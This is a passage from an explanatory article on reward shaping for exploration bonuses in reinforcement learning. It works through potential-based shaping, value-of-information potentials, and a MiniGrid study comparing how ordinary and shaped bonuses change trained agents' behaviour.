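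Curiosity bonuses are harder to convert because prediction error rises and falls. Lidayan and colleagues split the bonus into two potentials, one for the novelty of a state, measured by a fixed model's error, and one for the best accuracy a learning model has reached so far on a fixed set of transitions. In an eight-state corridor with a noisy television near the start, Q-learning with a strong ordinary curiosity bonus stayed at the television. With the converted bonus, it reached the reward at the far end sooner than it did without a bonus. However, the researchers had manually set the fixed model's errors to be larger in the half of the corridor farther from the start, so the bonus also contained a hint about where to go.

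### What the agent keeps after an episode

Lidayan and colleagues argue that the way PBIM cancels its bonuses is inappropriate for bonuses that represent the value of information, because observations don't lose all their value when an episode ends.

The objection is strong when the same environment repeats across episodes. Suppose the unknown arm in the ten-step example stays the same for 100 episodes and the test has a penalty of 3. Never testing earns 600, while testing once and remembering the result earns 797 on average. But an agent that judges each episode separately values testing at 5 and declining at 6, so it never tests. PBIM preserves the best policy for a single episode, so declining remains the best policy in each one, even though testing once would earn more over all 100.

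If a potential rises from 0 to 2 at the first test and then stays at 2, testing is worth 7 in the first episode. The agent tests, earns the bonus once, and has no reason to test again.

If the arm changes with every episode, last episode's result is useless and cancelling is better. The lasting potential then leads the agent to make one unnecessary test, with a loss of 1, which is still far better than the ordinary bonus of 2, which causes that loss in every episode. In general, if episodes have equal length and the agent always follows the best policy for the combined reward, the task return it gives up over all of training can't exceed the potential's total rise. PBIM's guarantee is exact from the first episode, while the lasting potential allows a limited loss in exchange for knowledge that later episodes can use.

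Lidayan and colleagues did cancel the potential at the end of each ten-pull trial in the slot-machine experiment. That is consistent with their objection, because the next trial has new arms and the learner can't use what it learned about the old ones.

### Cashing in the value of information

The theorems limit the harm a potential can do, but they don't show which potentials are useful. *Knowledge Is Reward* (Ambrogioni, 2021) derives a potential from the agent's beliefs.

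The starting point is the cross-value, the return an agent would get in environment e if it followed the policy that is best for environment e′. Ambrogioni draws both environments at random from the agent's current beliefs and averages the cross-values. The result, V_c, is the value of current information: what the agent would earn if it stopped learning now, picked one environment it considers possible, and acted as if that were the real one. The new reward is

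λ = r_E + γV_c(after) − V_c(before)

This is task reward plus potential-based shaping with V_c as the potential. Ambrogioni calls it predictive reward cashing because the agent receives the predicted benefit of information as soon as it gets the information.

In the ten-step example, the best policy is to pull the unknown arm if it is good and the safe arm otherwise. The table gives the four cross-values, which are equally likely before the test.

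| | Acts as if the arm is good | Acts as if the arm is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Arm is good | 10 | 6 |
| Arm is bad | 0 | 6 |

Before the test, V_c averages 5.5. After it, the agent's beliefs are correct, so V_c is either 10 or 6, which averages 8. Testing therefore gives an average immediate reward of 2.5 − c. Committing to the safe arm raises V_c from 5.5 to 6, which gives a reward of 0.5. An agent that compares only these immediate rewards tests when c is below 2, which is the optimal policy.

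If the unknown arm's reward is either 0.5 or 0, the safe arm is best in both cases. Every cross-value is then 6, and the test incurs its penalty without any gain.

The potential isn't always enough by itself, because V_c leaves out the value of what the agent could still learn. In Ambrogioni's method, the agent has to learn this missing value from λ, using standard value-learning algorithms. Ambrogioni reports that the method solved difficult information-gathering tasks on which standard algorithms failed. But the designer needs a set of possible environments, the best policy for each, and a way to update the agent's beliefs about the environments. The paper considers only problems where a simple rule updates the beliefs exactly.

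### What a finite training run reaches

All these theorems concern the policies that are best under the combined reward. A training run stops after a limited number of steps, and its final policy may be far from the best, with or without a bonus.

In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) measured how much bonuses change the behaviour that training actually produces. Several of the researchers, including Forbes, also developed GRM. The team trained PPO agents on five MiniGrid maps, with ten runs for each combination of map and method. The bonuses were a state count of the form 1/√N, a reward for randomness in the agent's own choices (max entropy), and ICM. Each agent trained with one of these bonuses, its GRM version, or no bonus.

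The effect on task return depended on the map. On the small DoorKey map, the agent without a bonus failed in two of its ten runs. All three ordinary bonuses produced high returns sooner, but GRM delayed them. On FourRooms, where the start and goal positions vary, every method except GRM with max entropy averaged a lower return than the agent without a bonus. In RedBlueDoors, where the agent must open two doors in the right order, ordinary state counting succeeded in all ten runs, but its GRM version came close to the best return in only seven.

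The researchers recorded how often each trained agent visited each position over 5,000 steps and added up the differences from the agent without a bonus. This sum, the policy divergence, is 0 if the two agents spend the same share of their time at each position and 2 if they never visit the same positions. In the table, the first number is for the ordinary bonus and the second for its GRM version. The researchers left out the largest map because most agents never learned it.

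| Bonus | DoorKey 8×8 | Empty 16×16 | FourRooms | RedBlueDoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State count | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Max entropy | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| ICM | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

GRM brought behaviour closer to the no-bonus agent's in five of the twelve comparisons and moved it further away in seven. The averages are almost the same, 0.59 without GRM and 0.60 with it.

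These figures don't contradict the theorem, and a higher divergence isn't necessarily worse. The agent without a bonus hadn't found the best policy either. In the empty room, it sometimes made an unnecessary turn, while the agent trained with max entropy and GRM followed the best route despite a divergence of 0.78. Two agents trained without a bonus would also differ from each other, but the study doesn't report by how much. For state counting on FourRooms and RedBlueDoors, the researchers chose a much smaller β for the GRM version, so those comparisons mix the effects of GRM and a smaller bonus.

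Training may have been too short. The stated settings come to about 2 million frames per run, although the paper also gives totals of 10 and 20 million. On the largest map, a 16-by-16 DoorKey, the agent without a bonus never learned the task. Ordinary state counting solved it in four runs out of ten, and the GRM version in six. That difference is too small to show that GRM helped, but the successful runs needed some kind of bonus to find the goal.
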